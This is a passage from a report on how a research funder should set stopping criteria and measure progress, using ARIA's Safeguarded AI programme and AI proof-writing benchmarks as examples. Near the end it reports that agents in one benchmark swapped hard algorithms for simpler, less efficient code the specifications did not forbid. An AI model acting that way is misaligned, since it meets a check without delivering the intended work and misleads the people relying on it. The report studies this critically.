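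The example treats everything short of full success as worthless, but a failed attempt to certify a grid controller might still produce a good proof checker. Suppose Phase 2 would produce tools worth £10m even if its main aim failed. The break-even probability at the gate then falls from 12% to under 6%, and committing to both phases at once is worth £5m. With the good gate the plan is worth £8.1m, so the option to stop still adds value, but the project is now worth funding without it.

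This applies only to benefits that Phase 2 would create. If Phase 1 has already produced the tools, the funder has them either way and should leave them out of the decision, like past spending. If the team could release a tool now but would hold it back to continue, the funder should also count the resulting loss against Phase 2.

Roberts and Weitzman analyse a second kind of project, in which the funder can take the benefits at any stage and the only value of more research is to improve the decision. Research is then most useful when the options look equally good, as when a planner cannot tell whether a coal or a nuclear power station would be better. A funder deciding whether to release or drop a tool is in a similar position and should pay for more tests only if the choice is close.

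### Results that arrive only at the end

An early gate is worth little if the important evidence comes at the end. Roberts and Weitzman show that when most of the uncertainty disappears late, a large project at an early stage has to look almost profitable on the ordinary calculation to be worth funding. When cheap early work resolves most of the uncertainty, as wind-tunnel tests do for a new aircraft, the early threshold can be very low. If the evidence would come late, the funder should look for an informative test that can be run earlier. If none exists, it should judge the project as a single bet, which in the example means not starting.

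Sudden breakthroughs are harder to allow for, and Roberts and Weitzman leave them out. A mathematician may have nothing to show for a year and then find the key idea in a week. Suppose that only 30% of the projects that would succeed have a breakthrough before the gate, and that no other project appears to have one. The plan is still worth about £3m, because every project that passes goes on to succeed. But a project with no breakthrough has a 7% chance of success, below the 12% break-even, so the funder should stop it. This would cancel seven out of every ten projects that would have succeeded. A later gate would catch more of them, and would be worthwhile if the extra months of work cost less than the additional successes are worth.

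## Writing criteria for stopping

A gate only helps if the funder is willing to act on a bad result. By then, the team has hired people, the programme director has defended the project in public, and someone can usually argue that another six months would fix the problem. Writing the stopping criterion before work starts, when nobody knows whose project it will end, makes it harder for the funder to talk itself out of stopping later.

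### The parts of a criterion

The imaginary project to certify grid controllers might have the rule "stop if no team has certified a controller for a 100-node grid within 18 months". The rule has a threshold and a date, but people could still disagree about whether a team had met the threshold. A team could pick an unusually simple grid, or produce a certificate that took so much computing time that nobody would pay for another. If the certificate held for most levels of demand but not all, the team might call it a success, but a sceptic would not.

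A criterion that can settle such arguments needs six parts:

- A hypothesis, which is the claim the money is meant to test. Here it might be that the cost of certification grows slowly enough with the size of the grid for a real regional grid, with 3,200 nodes, to be affordable.
- An observable that someone outside the team can measure, such as the processor-hours needed to produce a certificate that the checker accepts, on test grids supplied by the funder.
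- A threshold, which is the value of the observable at which the funder stops.
- A date late enough for an honest attempt and early enough that most of the money is unspent.
- A named decision-maker.
- A default, which is what happens if the evidence is missing or unclear.

The threshold should follow from the hypothesis. Suppose nobody would pay for more than 100,000 processor-hours to certify the regional grid, and the team needs 100 hours for a grid of 100 nodes. Getting from 100 nodes to 3,200 takes five doublings. If each doubling multiplies the effort by r, the regional grid is affordable when

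$$100\,r^5 \le 100{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad r \le 1000^{1/5} \approx 4$$

The team can measure r on grids of 25, 50 and 100 nodes, but that covers only two doublings, and small errors in r grow quickly over five more. If r is 3, the regional grid needs about 24,000 hours, and if r is 5, it needs over 300,000. The funder could therefore treat an r below 3 as a pass and an r above 5 as a failure, and state in advance that anything in between is inconclusive.

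Many stopping criteria don't cover unclear results, which are common in research. The right default depends on why the funder chose the project. A long shot should continue only if its prospects have improved, so an unclear result should end it, perhaps after one short extension. Work that was already worth funding in full can continue, because an unclear result gives little reason to change the decision. A theory project whose evidence comes late may also be worth continuing, though the funder should then expect to learn little from an early gate.

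The decision-maker should be someone who does not lose much by stopping. That rules out the team and may rule out a programme director who has built a reputation on the method. It also helps to have an outside laboratory measure and report r, so that the director can still decide to continue but can't dispute how well the method scaled.

A stopping criterion can't force a funder to stop, since whoever wrote the rule can usually waive it. The rule can still make waivers uncomfortable, for instance by requiring the director to publish a reason. Some waivers will be justified. If a team missed its threshold because a supplier delivered a faulty test grid, stopping the project would cancel good work.

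### Four grounds for stopping

A funder may want to stop a programme because the method fails, because others will deliver the result anyway, because the result would no longer matter, or because no team is good enough. Each reason needs different evidence. The four criteria below are original to this report and use invented figures, and ARIA has published nothing like them.

For a method that might fail, the grid example gives:

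> At month 18, an outside laboratory reports how fast certification effort grows on the funder's test grids. If effort rises more than fivefold with each doubling of grid size, the funder ends work on this method. If it rises less than threefold, work continues. Otherwise, the team gets three more months, after which work ends unless the increase is less than fourfold. The programme director decides and publishes the figure.

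If this criterion is met, work stops on one way of producing certificates. Meeting it is only weak evidence about whether other methods would work, and the same team might be well placed to try one.

A team can also succeed and still not be worth funding, because its customers could get the same thing elsewhere. A criterion for a proof-writing tool might be:

> At month 12, an outside tester gives 40 new verification tasks to the team's tool and to the best commercially available AI tools, with the same budget per task. If the commercial tools complete at least 90% as many tasks as the team's tool, the funder ends development of the team's tool. If the tester cannot run a fair comparison, funding continues for three months and the tester tries once more. The programme director decides.

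If the team's tool completed 30 tasks and general AI tools completed 27, the criterion would apply, although a gap of three tasks could easily be luck. The bigger difficulty is that the funder is deciding whether the tool will be useful when it is finished, and general AI tools may improve a lot by then. A tool that is slightly ahead at month 12 could be well behind at month 27.

The third ground concerns demand. A certified controller is of little use if grid operators have bought something else, or if a regulator would never allow it to run:

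> By month 15, at least one grid operator must sign an agreement to try a certified controller on part of its live network if the controller meets stated targets, and must assign two of its own engineers to prepare. A letter of interest does not count. If no operator has done both by then, the funder ends the grid application. The agency's chief executive decides.

The chief executive decides here because the programme director chose the application. The criterion requires engineers because operators can express interest without committing anything. Its default is harsh, because a slow legal department could end a good project, but the funder can allow for that by starting negotiations early.

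Before a large award, the funder may find that the idea is good and that none of the applicants could carry it out:

By 15 December, an applicant must have signed commitments from a research lead and a security lead, and at least three of four outside reviewers, writing separately, must estimate its chance of meeting the first-year milestone at 30% or more. If no applicant qualifies, the funder makes no award and the money returns to the programme. The programme director may reject a qualifying applicant but may not approve one that fails these criteria.

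Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's study of venture capital scores suggests that reviewers' estimates are weak evidence. The signed commitments matter more, because a reviewer can't create them by being optimistic.

It is often hard to tell which ground for stopping applies. If a team misses a technical milestone, the method may be flawed or the team may be weak, and these call for opposite responses. Funding two teams to try the same method helps to show which is at fault, because if one succeeds, the method was probably not the problem. ARIA could not have made this comparison in the machine-learning area of Safeguarded AI, because it planned to give one organisation the whole £18m. If that organisation had failed, ARIA would have learned little about whether to try again with a different one.

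### ARIA's power to end a grant

Under its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), ARIA can stop a project without a stopping criterion. It reviews each grant every quarter against the agreed outputs, and can then let the work continue, raise or cut the funding, redefine the outputs, require remedial work, or end the grant. A team may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA asks for, so ARIA can also redirect a project fairly easily. The letter is a template, and the two sides can agree changes to it, so the terms of individual grants may differ.

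ARIA can end the grant immediately if a team commits a material breach, fails to start within 30 days, or does not improve after remedial work, but it must first allow a reasonable chance to fix any fixable problem. Either side can also end all or part of the grant at any time with 60 days' notice, even if no one is at fault. ARIA must then cover certain unavoidable costs, mainly from cancelled subcontracts, but its total payments cannot exceed the original grant. Subcontracts worth more than £250,000 must end automatically when the grant does. ARIA generally does not pay redundancy costs, with a narrow exception for named staff the team hired for the project.

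One term comes close to a criterion for team quality. If a key researcher leaves, the team has 60 days to nominate a successor or agree to move the grant to another organisation. If ARIA rejects the proposal, it can end the grant with 30 days' notice. The term applies only when a key researcher leaves, so it doesn't address a team that was never strong enough.

So the contractual cost of stopping is low, but the judgement involved and the effect on its reputation might hold ARIA back. A researcher deciding whether to leave a permanent job to join a funded team can see that ARIA could end the funding within two months, but can't tell what result would lead it to do so. A published criterion would reduce that uncertainty without taking away any of ARIA's powers.

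### The people who decide

Programme directors have most of the practical influence. In the machine-learning call, Dalrymple said that directors choose the portfolio of projects with advice from internal and external reviewers, and must justify their recommendations within ARIA before final selection. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), its model also relies on directors being free to cut projects and move money at short notice. The chair, Matt Clifford, wrote that directors need the freedom to stop projects as well as to expand them quickly. The board approves the annual plan and decides how much risk ARIA should accept.

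ARIA does not try to spend its whole budget, and it counts this flexibility as a way of getting value for money. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3m of an authorised £183.9m. Many public bodies fear that an underspend this year will mean a smaller budget next year, which gives them a reason to keep paying for weak projects. ARIA seems less exposed to that pressure, but slow hiring or late contracts can cause an underspend as easily as strict decisions can, so the figure is not evidence that ARIA stops projects when it should.

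ARIA also added "Portfolio management too passive" to its top strategic risks that year. In response, it introduced annual reviews of whether each programme is still relevant and still working on the most important questions. Staff responded to 96% of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days, but this figure doesn't show whether the responses changed anything. A team that reported a serious problem could also wait six weeks, nearly half a quarter, for a response that still met the 30-day target.

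ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Its *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that this limit makes them more decisive by forcing them to cut projects that are not working. That seems right for the first half of a term, when a director can still spend the money on something better. It is less convincing near the end, because money freed with nine months left can't pay for much new research, and cancelling a project then leaves the director with a visible failure and no time to replace the project.

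A handover may do more than the deadline to get work stopped, because a new director has less reason to defend old choices. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI for almost three years before Ammann took over. But ARIA notes that Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start, so the change brought more continuity than fresh judgement. An outsider might have dropped parts of the original plan sooner, but would also have been more likely to drop something valuable because its purpose wasn't obvious.

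### The conditions ARIA published

Safeguarded AI's clearest planned gate was for the software teams in its tooling area. After 12 months, Dalrymple would judge the proof-checking teams on how thoroughly they had established what the software needed to do. Teams building interfaces would have to show that they could identify, design and test a small set of them. The review was meant to confirm that each project had a viable way forward, redirect it if necessary, and close it if it had none.

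This gate has a date and something to inspect, but no threshold. "No viable way forward" is also a hard test to fail, because almost any competent team can describe a plausible next step. To stop a project, ARIA would in effect have to show that no approach could work. A stricter criterion would require the team to show that its own approach is viable, for example by having three theory teams confirm that the requirements cover the example problems they supplied.

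Dalrymple also planned a more concrete measure for interface teams over the full contract: reviews by other teams in the programme. As users, those teams would be well placed to judge whether an interface was useful, but they would also meet the interface teams every quarter and depend on the same budget. They might hesitate to write a review that could end a colleague's funding. Anonymous reviews would help only a little, because with three to six software teams in total, a team could probably guess who wrote each review.

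For each tooling project, applicants drafted quarterly milestones and then revised them with ARIA. Decisions to continue, redirect or end the project would depend on these and possibly other agreed milestones. Having applicants write the first draft makes sense when they understand the work better than the funder does, but it also lets them choose targets they expect to hit. In the machine-learning area, Dalrymple likewise asked applicants to propose initial technical milestones, which the two sides would settle at the start of the award.

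Dalrymple warned that the bar for the machine-learning call would be high and that ARIA might make no award if it lacked "sufficient levels of confidence" in every team. This is the fourth ground for stopping, stated without a threshold. After ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area that Dalrymple had planned, it opened a cybersecurity call with a similar condition. ARIA reviews applications to that call in quarterly batches, expects to fund only a few projects, and may make no awards in any given round.

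Withholding an award is easy, because nobody loses a job and the rejected applicants can't prove they would have succeeded. A rolling call makes it easier still, because a good team can apply again three months later. ARIA used its strongest defaults before it committed money, and its vaguest wording for projects already under way.

ARIA's tooling and machine-learning calls, programme page and annual report contain no numerical threshold for stopping Safeguarded AI work. The two calls offered about £33m, more than half the programme's budget. The closest thing to a threshold was a requirement that machine-learning applicants raise at least £3.6m elsewhere, but that was a condition for entry. Individual contracts may contain tighter technical targets, but outsiders can't hold ARIA to them without seeing them.

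### A stricter gate in another ARIA programme

ARIA has written a more precise gate for a project outside provable safety. Its grant *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025) funds research at Southern Cross University in Australia on spraying sea salt into clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. The full project would cost an estimated £15m. ARIA committed about £1.04m for the first 19 months and offered up to £3.96m more if the university raised £10m from other sources.

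| Part of the criterion | Tooling gate | Machine-learning award | Cloud-brightening gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The teams understand what to build | One organisation can carry out the research | Others will pay two-thirds of the cost |
| Observable | Requirements and early designs | A proposal and an interview | Evidence of funding, such as signed agreements |
| Threshold | A "viable way forward" | "Sufficient" confidence | £10m, or a smaller project |
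| Date | 12 months after the start | December 2025 | 19 months after the start |
| Decision-maker | ARIA | ARIA | ARIA, at its sole discretion |
| Unclear evidence | Not stated | No award | The grant expires |

The last row matters most. The cloud-brightening grant ends at month 19, so the project stops unless ARIA decides to continue it, whereas Safeguarded AI's software teams received full-term awards that ARIA would have to decide to end early. Someone who is busy, undecided or reluctant to disappoint a team will tend to leave things as they are, which ends the cloud-brightening project but lets the software projects continue.

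Even the stricter grant has vague scientific criteria. At month 36, ARIA would choose between the university's existing sprayer and a new prototype by comparing their output, reliability and suitability for use at sea. The project aims for about ten times the existing output, but the gate sets no minimum. Sensibly, the team goes back to testing the existing equipment if the new nozzle design is not ready by month 27, so one failed component doesn't have to end the project.

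A provable-safety project could have a similar fallback. If a new type of certificate did not work by a set date, the team could certify a smaller system with an older, more limited one. The programme would keep the application without the new method, and the application teams would know in advance what they might have to work with.

### Hypotheses and phase targets

Dalrymple had described some of the underlying scientific bets before the programme began. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short plan that Dalrymple published online in December 2022, named several claims on which the approach depended:

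- Scientific sufficiency: it is feasible to train a world model that is accurate enough to help end the period of acute risk from AI, and that human experts can still understand.
- Deontic sufficiency: people can find an understandable set of conditions on what happens in the model which, if met, make existential safety highly likely. It must also be possible to meet them with technology within scientific reach.
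- Model-checking feasibility: developers can train AI controllers whose performance and safety a verified checker can bound with high confidence, soon enough for the approach to be worth adopting.
- Time-bounded optimisation: if AI systems pursue goals only over a limited period, they can perform well without locking in a particular future.

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explained the plan to a wider audience and treated these hypotheses as central. ("Davidad" is the name Dalrymple uses online.) The hypotheses are useful because they identify what would have to be true for the plan to work. For example, a funder could see that the plan would fail if nobody could write the safety conditions, even with an excellent proof checker.

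They are not yet stopping criteria, though, because most are claims that something is feasible. No number of failures would refute such a claim, since the next team might still succeed. To get a criterion, the funder has to replace "this is feasible" with "a team with this budget will do this much by this date". For model checking, the claim might be that a £2m project can certify a controller for a 100-node grid within 18 months, with effort growing less than fourfold each time the number of nodes doubles. If that is false, the broad hypothesis may still be true, but the funder has a reason to stop paying for this attempt.

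DARPA has long asked for such tests in advance. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, gave proposers a list of questions that ends by asking for the midterm and final "exams" that would show whether the work had succeeded. DARPA solicitations often go further and publish targets for each phase before applicants bid. Because the agency writes these targets, teams cannot pick easy ones.

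A published target is not a full stopping criterion, because a project can miss it and continue. A target can also go out of date. If DARPA or ARIA had set one for automated proof-writing in early 2024, a general AI tool might have beaten it two years later without any help from the programme. Teams can also improve a number without improving what it was meant to measure. A fixed target therefore works best for something that AI progress alone won't change, such as whether an operator has agreed to a trial. For proof-writing, the funder may have to fix the method of comparison in advance and measure the number when the comparison is made.

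ARPA-E, a US government agency for high-risk energy research, puts more weight on frequent contact. Its programme managers review projects every quarter. Steven Chu, who set up the agency as US energy secretary, said in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026) that managers asked researchers which parts of a project had to work for the whole to succeed, and pushed them to tackle those first. Otherwise, he said, researchers would do the safe parts to report progress and keep their funding. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E project data to study this active style of management.

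Quarterly contact gives a manager much more information than a single number. It also leaves the decision to someone who has spent months getting to know the team. Chu founded the agency and has reason to think well of its methods, and the account contains no figures on how often managers stopped the right projects. The two approaches can work together. A manager who sees the team every quarter can notice when a threshold no longer makes sense, and checking progress against the threshold can help the manager notice when familiarity has made them too lenient.

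### Why organisations keep weak projects

Evidence from drug development suggests that organisations are slow to stop projects when they have nothing else to work on. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with younger ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. Phase I trials are small and test safety, Phase II trials are early tests of effectiveness, and Phase III trials are large.

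The younger companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. If their drugs had been better, more of them should have succeeded later. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up, while those with several could drop the weak ones. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves, which could afford to carry on.

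Drug companies differ from research agencies, and the study did not assign drugs to companies at random. Still, the planned machine-learning organisation, with one large award for a single research agenda, would have closely resembled the younger firms. If its methods had failed after a year, its leaders would have had half the money left and good reason to ask for more time. They might have sincerely believed that success was close. A programme director with a dozen other projects was better placed to judge, which is a reason for ARIA to make the stopping decision itself and release the money in instalments.

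Directors can have the same problem on a larger scale. A director who has built a programme around one thesis may readily drop individual projects but still be unable to drop the thesis. ARIA's annual programme reviews could be a reasonable check if people outside the programme took part and could recommend closing a whole area.

### Tolerance for early failure

Researchers who expect strict stopping may avoid difficult work, a harm that does not show up in any single decision. In *Motivating Innovation*, Gustavo Manso (2011) analysed how to pay someone who can either use a known method or explore a new one. He found that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and to reward success in the long run. Job security and quick feedback also help.

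An example with invented numbers shows why. A team has two years and makes one attempt a year. The familiar method succeeds 60% of the time. A new method has a 45% chance of being completely reliable and otherwise never works. If the new method fails in the first year, the team can go back to the familiar one.

| Funder's policy after a first-year failure | Expected successes, familiar method | Expected successes, new method first |
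|---|---|---|
| Keep funding the team | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| End the team's funding | 0.96 | 0.90 |

If the funder is patient, trying the new method is the better choice, because the team learns something it can use in the second year. If the funder ends the team's funding after one failure, the familiar method is the better choice. The strict policy makes the team more cautious, and the funder may never notice, because it sees a good record of successes and cannot count the experiments nobody tried.

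Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso looked for this effect among life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funded people for several years at a time, let them change direction and reviewed them leniently the first time. The government grants had shorter cycles and more closely defined projects.

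After their appointment, the institute's investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and about 96% more in the most-cited 1%. They also published more papers that were cited very little, as expected if they were taking more risks. But the institute chose its investigators and funded them generously, so statistical matching can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effects of talent and money.

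These findings conflict with strict stopping less than they seem to. The institute was patient with scientists, who were free to abandon a failing idea themselves, whereas Guedj and Scharfstein found problems where abandoning an idea threatened the organisation. A funder can therefore be strict about methods while remaining patient with the people who use them. Chu told Grove that ARPA-E would end funding for a daring project that failed, but would not hold the failure against the researchers when they next applied. Jacques Carolan, who runs ARIA's neurotechnology programme, similarly described asking teams whether they were willing to change direction when the science did not work out.

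A promise about future applications is worth less to a researcher whose salary stops in 60 days. A funder could make the promise more credible by continuing to pay staff for a short period after a project ends. Suppose the £18m machine-learning organisation had spent £9m a year, and six months of staff pay would have cost £2m. If the guarantee had led its leaders to report a fatal problem six months earlier, ARIA would have saved £4.5m, or £2.5m after covering the staff pay. The funder would need some evidence of an honest attempt, since otherwise a team could collect the money by giving up early.

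This only works if the people have other work to move to. A specialist in one kind of certificate can often switch to another, but a group formed to build grid controllers may have little to offer a cybersecurity project. Time is a stricter limit, because Safeguarded AI closes at the end of 2027, whereas the institute could be patient because its appointments lasted for years and it expected to renew many of them. A team that failed in its first year could try again, but by mid-2027 there would be too little time left, however tolerant ARIA wanted to be.

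The sensible compromise is to vary the strictness of the criteria with the type of work and the time left. Theory teams should have a protected first period in which a failed idea doesn't count against them, provided they report it. Projects that depend on an outside customer can have a firm deadline much sooner, because a missing customer is easy to observe and another year of research is unlikely to produce one. When a criterion ends work on a method, the funder should decide separately whether to keep the team, and should tell the team this before it starts work.

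## Measuring progress in theory, tools and proofs

A stopping criterion depends on a measure of progress, but no single measure covers all of provable-safety research. Theorists produce definitions, software teams produce a proof checker, and application teams produce controllers for users such as grid operators, who may not want them. A funder can track anything from how often researchers use each other's results to how many years experts expect the whole approach to take. Any of these measures can improve without bringing the programme closer to a guarantee that people can rely on.

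### Reuse of theory

Dalrymple expected theorists to change problems often, perhaps every month, which made a fixed list of deliverables a poor test. In the original thesis, Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. A team would get credit both for using other teams' results and for producing results that others used.

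If reuse rises, the separate projects are probably growing into one body of theory, which ARIA needed because it wanted a single language definition at the end. Measuring reuse can also reveal when a dozen teams are each doing good work that doesn't fit together, which project-by-project reviews would miss.

A count of how often teams build on each other's results is easy to inflate, because teams that meet every quarter and know the funder is counting will cite each other. A stricter count would include a link only if the later result would fail without the earlier one. Even real reuse can mislead if it is all among theorists, who can build a consistent structure that no programmer can use. Suppose the teams report 40 links in a year, of which 38 are between theorists. The other two, where a developer implemented a definition or an application team wrote a model with it, are probably better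 evidence of progress than the 38. Counting reuse also undervalues negative results. A proof that some way of combining models cannot work might save several teams a year of work, but nobody will build on it.

Reviewers can give credit for a result like that, but they may share the programme's assumptions. Ammann's revised thesis relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, and most people who can check such work in detail are category theorists. They can judge whether a theorem is correct and deep, but a control engineer or a database developer would be a better judge of whether it helps.

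ARIA could also measure how many kinds of mathematical model the common language covers. Dalrymple listed more than a dozen that it should unify, including differential equations and several types of random process. I would count a kind of model only once a team has written a test problem of that kind in the language and checked a proof about the problem, because a very general language can express almost anything and still be too slow to reason in.

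### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues provide three scales for technical capability, ranking methods by how much safety each would give if it worked. Fuzzing, in the last column, uses an automated tool to generate inputs that might make a system fail.

| Level | World model (W) | Specification (S) | Verifier (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
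| 2 | AI-generated causal models, compared with human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Fuzzing from outside the system |
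| 5 | None needed, as the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want | Level 6, plus a targeted search for failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a limit on what remains unchecked |
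| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to read |

The imaginary grid controller with a proved blackout risk of just under 1 in 10,000 would be at W3, S3 and V9 if experts had audited the whole grid model.

In the original thesis, Dalrymple aimed for W2 to W4 in world modelling, V6 for AI systems that reason about a world model, and V7 to V9 for safety guarantees. The programme had first asked for sound bounds, which are V9, but Dalrymple lowered the minimum after public feedback. A team could therefore meet the programme's target with a V7 method, which would eventually find every failure but doesn't show how many remain when it stops. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need V8 or higher.

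Dalrymple did not name a target level for specifications. The plan, in which AI helps draft them and experts supervise, comes closest to S5. Without a stated target, a team could verify one narrow property at S3 and still meet every level set in the thesis.

Moving up a level gives a team a stronger kind of argument, but the level does not measure how well the team applied the method. A badly wrong grid model is still W3 if experts audited it and missed the mistake. The scales also ignore size, so a ten-node grid and a national one can have identical scores. Averaging the three levels makes no sense, because a V9 proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect is only as trustworthy as the simulator. It would be better to report all three alongside the size of the system. If a model mixes levels, for example by representing sensors strictly and people loosely, the team should report the lowest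 level on which the safety claim depends.

### Problem size, scope and scale

Dalrymple wanted application areas whose problems come in a range of sizes, from n1 to n5. The grids in this table are invented.

| Size | Dalrymple's description, paraphrased | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | Almost trivial | 2 nodes: one generator and one village |
| n2 | Solvable with mathematical analysis, but tricky | 10 nodes |
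| n3 | Useful in practice, but routine for existing methods | 100 nodes: a town |
| n4 | At the limit of what seems practical today | 800 nodes: a county |
| n5 | Transformative if it became practical | 3,200 nodes: a region |

At n1 and n2, a team can show that its modelling, training and checking tools work together. Comparison with existing controllers becomes worthwhile at n3. Ordinary methods can already run a grid of that size, so the new result would be a certificate obtained without losing too much performance. Dalrymple also asked for application areas with existing predictors or controllers, to give teams something to compare against.

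The size a team has reached is a poor predictor of whether it will reach the next one. Suppose two teams both certify the 800-node grid, one in 2,700 processor-hours and the other in 12,500. If the first team's processor-hours triple with every doubling of the grid and the second's grow fivefold, only the first is likely to reach n5 within the 100,000 hours allowed by the earlier stopping criterion. Teams should therefore report the processor-hours used at every size.

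The funder should also fix the test cases at the start. Dalrymple defined n4 by what seems practical "today", so a problem could move from n4 to n3 because tools developed outside the programme improved. Node counts can also be a poor measure of difficulty, since a small grid with many batteries and solar panels may be harder to certify than a larger one with a few big power stations.

In the revised thesis, Ammann measures progress on two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that researchers can model and verify. It grows as they move from discrete to continuous systems, from known probabilities to ranges of probabilities, from one program to many running at once, or from software alone to software that depends on hardware and physical processes. Scale mainly measures how close verified work is to real use. It runs from toy examples through components and subsystems to code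 that stays verified as people change it, combine it with other systems and attack it.

Scope and scale can change independently. A verified network component that a company maintains is low in scope but high in scale, whereas a certified neural controller for a simulated ten-node grid is high in scope but low in scale. Because ARIA has started with cybersecurity, it will probably see gains in scale first, and these will be weak evidence about grid controllers.

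Neither axis has units, and the targets will keep changing. Ammann plans to reset the standard for ambition as AI improves, and the cybersecurity teams choose a new target every eight weeks. This is sensible for deciding what to work on, but it makes results hard to compare over time. A team that verifies an easy component in one cycle and half of a much harder one in the next may appear to have slowed down. ARIA could keep a few old targets and have the teams verify them again twice a year with current tools, recording the time and cost.

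### The cost of a proof

ARIA's cybersecurity call cites 27 person-years of work for seL4, or about 340 lines of code per person-year. It also cites about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof for CompCert, a compiler proved to translate C programs correctly, which is roughly 17,000 lines of proof per person-year. The two rates aren't comparable, because the first counts code that people run and the second counts proof text that only the checker has to process. Lines of verified code are the better unit, since a long proof is worth no more than a short proof of the same thing.

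Six person-years is also unlikely to be the total effort spent on CompCert. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) puts its development at roughly 20 years so far. Software changes constantly once people use it, so a funder should measure the effort needed to verify it again after a change as well as the effort needed for the first proof.

If the cost per verified line falls, verification is becoming affordable for more software, but person-years no longer measure all of that cost. ARIA expects a typical cybersecurity team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. If I assume a team of three at £150,000 per person per year, labour costs about £70,000 per cycle. Counting only labour could miss almost three-quarters of the total.

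AI may also reduce only the work that is easiest to automate. Suppose that 20 of seL4's 27 person-years went on proofs and seven on design and specification (this split is invented). If AI cut the effort for proofs by a factor of 100, the total would fall to 7.2 person-years, less than a fourfold saving. Further progress on proofs would then barely reduce the total, and the funder would learn more from the effort needed for each audited specification.

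### Benchmarks for verified software

The benchmark that ARIA cites is for "vericoding", in which an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and tested nine off-the-shelf models on those that passed their quality checks. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The model usually has to supply more of the proof in Lean than in Dafny and Verus, where automatic solvers do much of the reasoning.

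| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

ARIA quotes the rates in the first column. A user can achieve these in practice by running all nine models and keeping any proof that the checker accepts, but this costs much more than running one model.

Pooling the models also exaggerates the trend. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, Bursuc and colleagues report a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but they compare one model's result with the combined result of several. The best single model reached 89%, so the like-for-like gain was 21 percentage points, not 28.

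A high score can also come from easy specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications. They left another 4,006 Lean tasks out of the main results because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. The models solved 42% of those, compared with 27% of the main Lean set. Most tasks involved a single function, and typical solutions were under 100 lines, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can verify a whole system.

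Results from 2026 suggest that AI has become very good at writing proofs when people have already decided exactly what to prove. Kan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma (an intermediate theorem) at a time, with up to 30 attempts and feedback from the checker. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. A single non-trivial lemma there can take an expert days. It also proved all 318 in another library, where earlier AI systems had managed barely one in eight. (The researchers call their system Aria, but it has nothing to do with the agency.)

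Iris has existed since 2015, so the model may have seen many of the human proofs during training. However, the model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated from the original proof language to Lean, which is some evidence against simple memorisation. A bigger limitation is that experts had already divided the theory into lemmas, and finding the right lemmas is often much of the work.

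In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 90 minutes to write and verify the code for a whole repository in Lean, with specifications already supplied. The 43 repositories had 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories.

Repositories averaged 63 specifications each, so if the failures had been spread at random, almost no repository would have been complete. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in a few repositories. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository typically depended on the same few missing invariants, which are facts that stay true as a program runs. The percentage of properties proved is therefore a poor guide to the number of finished systems. Finished systems matter more for security, because an attacker may need only one unproved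 property. More capable models have come out since these tests, so the current score is probably higher.

In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. The new code was correct but less efficient, which the specifications did not forbid. For a grid controller that has to respond within seconds, the same substitution could be a serious failure.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real software problems described in ordinary language and used the known fixes to construct a correct formal specification for each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95.1% of the problems with these specifications and 85.0% without them. When the model had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without any, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Its specifications usually left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

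Ma and colleagues also report that the model's specifications failed the audit for 92% of the problems it didn't solve and 51% of those it did. Both rates are higher than the 44% implied by the overall figure, so the breakdown and the overall figure must use different counting methods. With either method, a working fix is weak evidence of a good specification.

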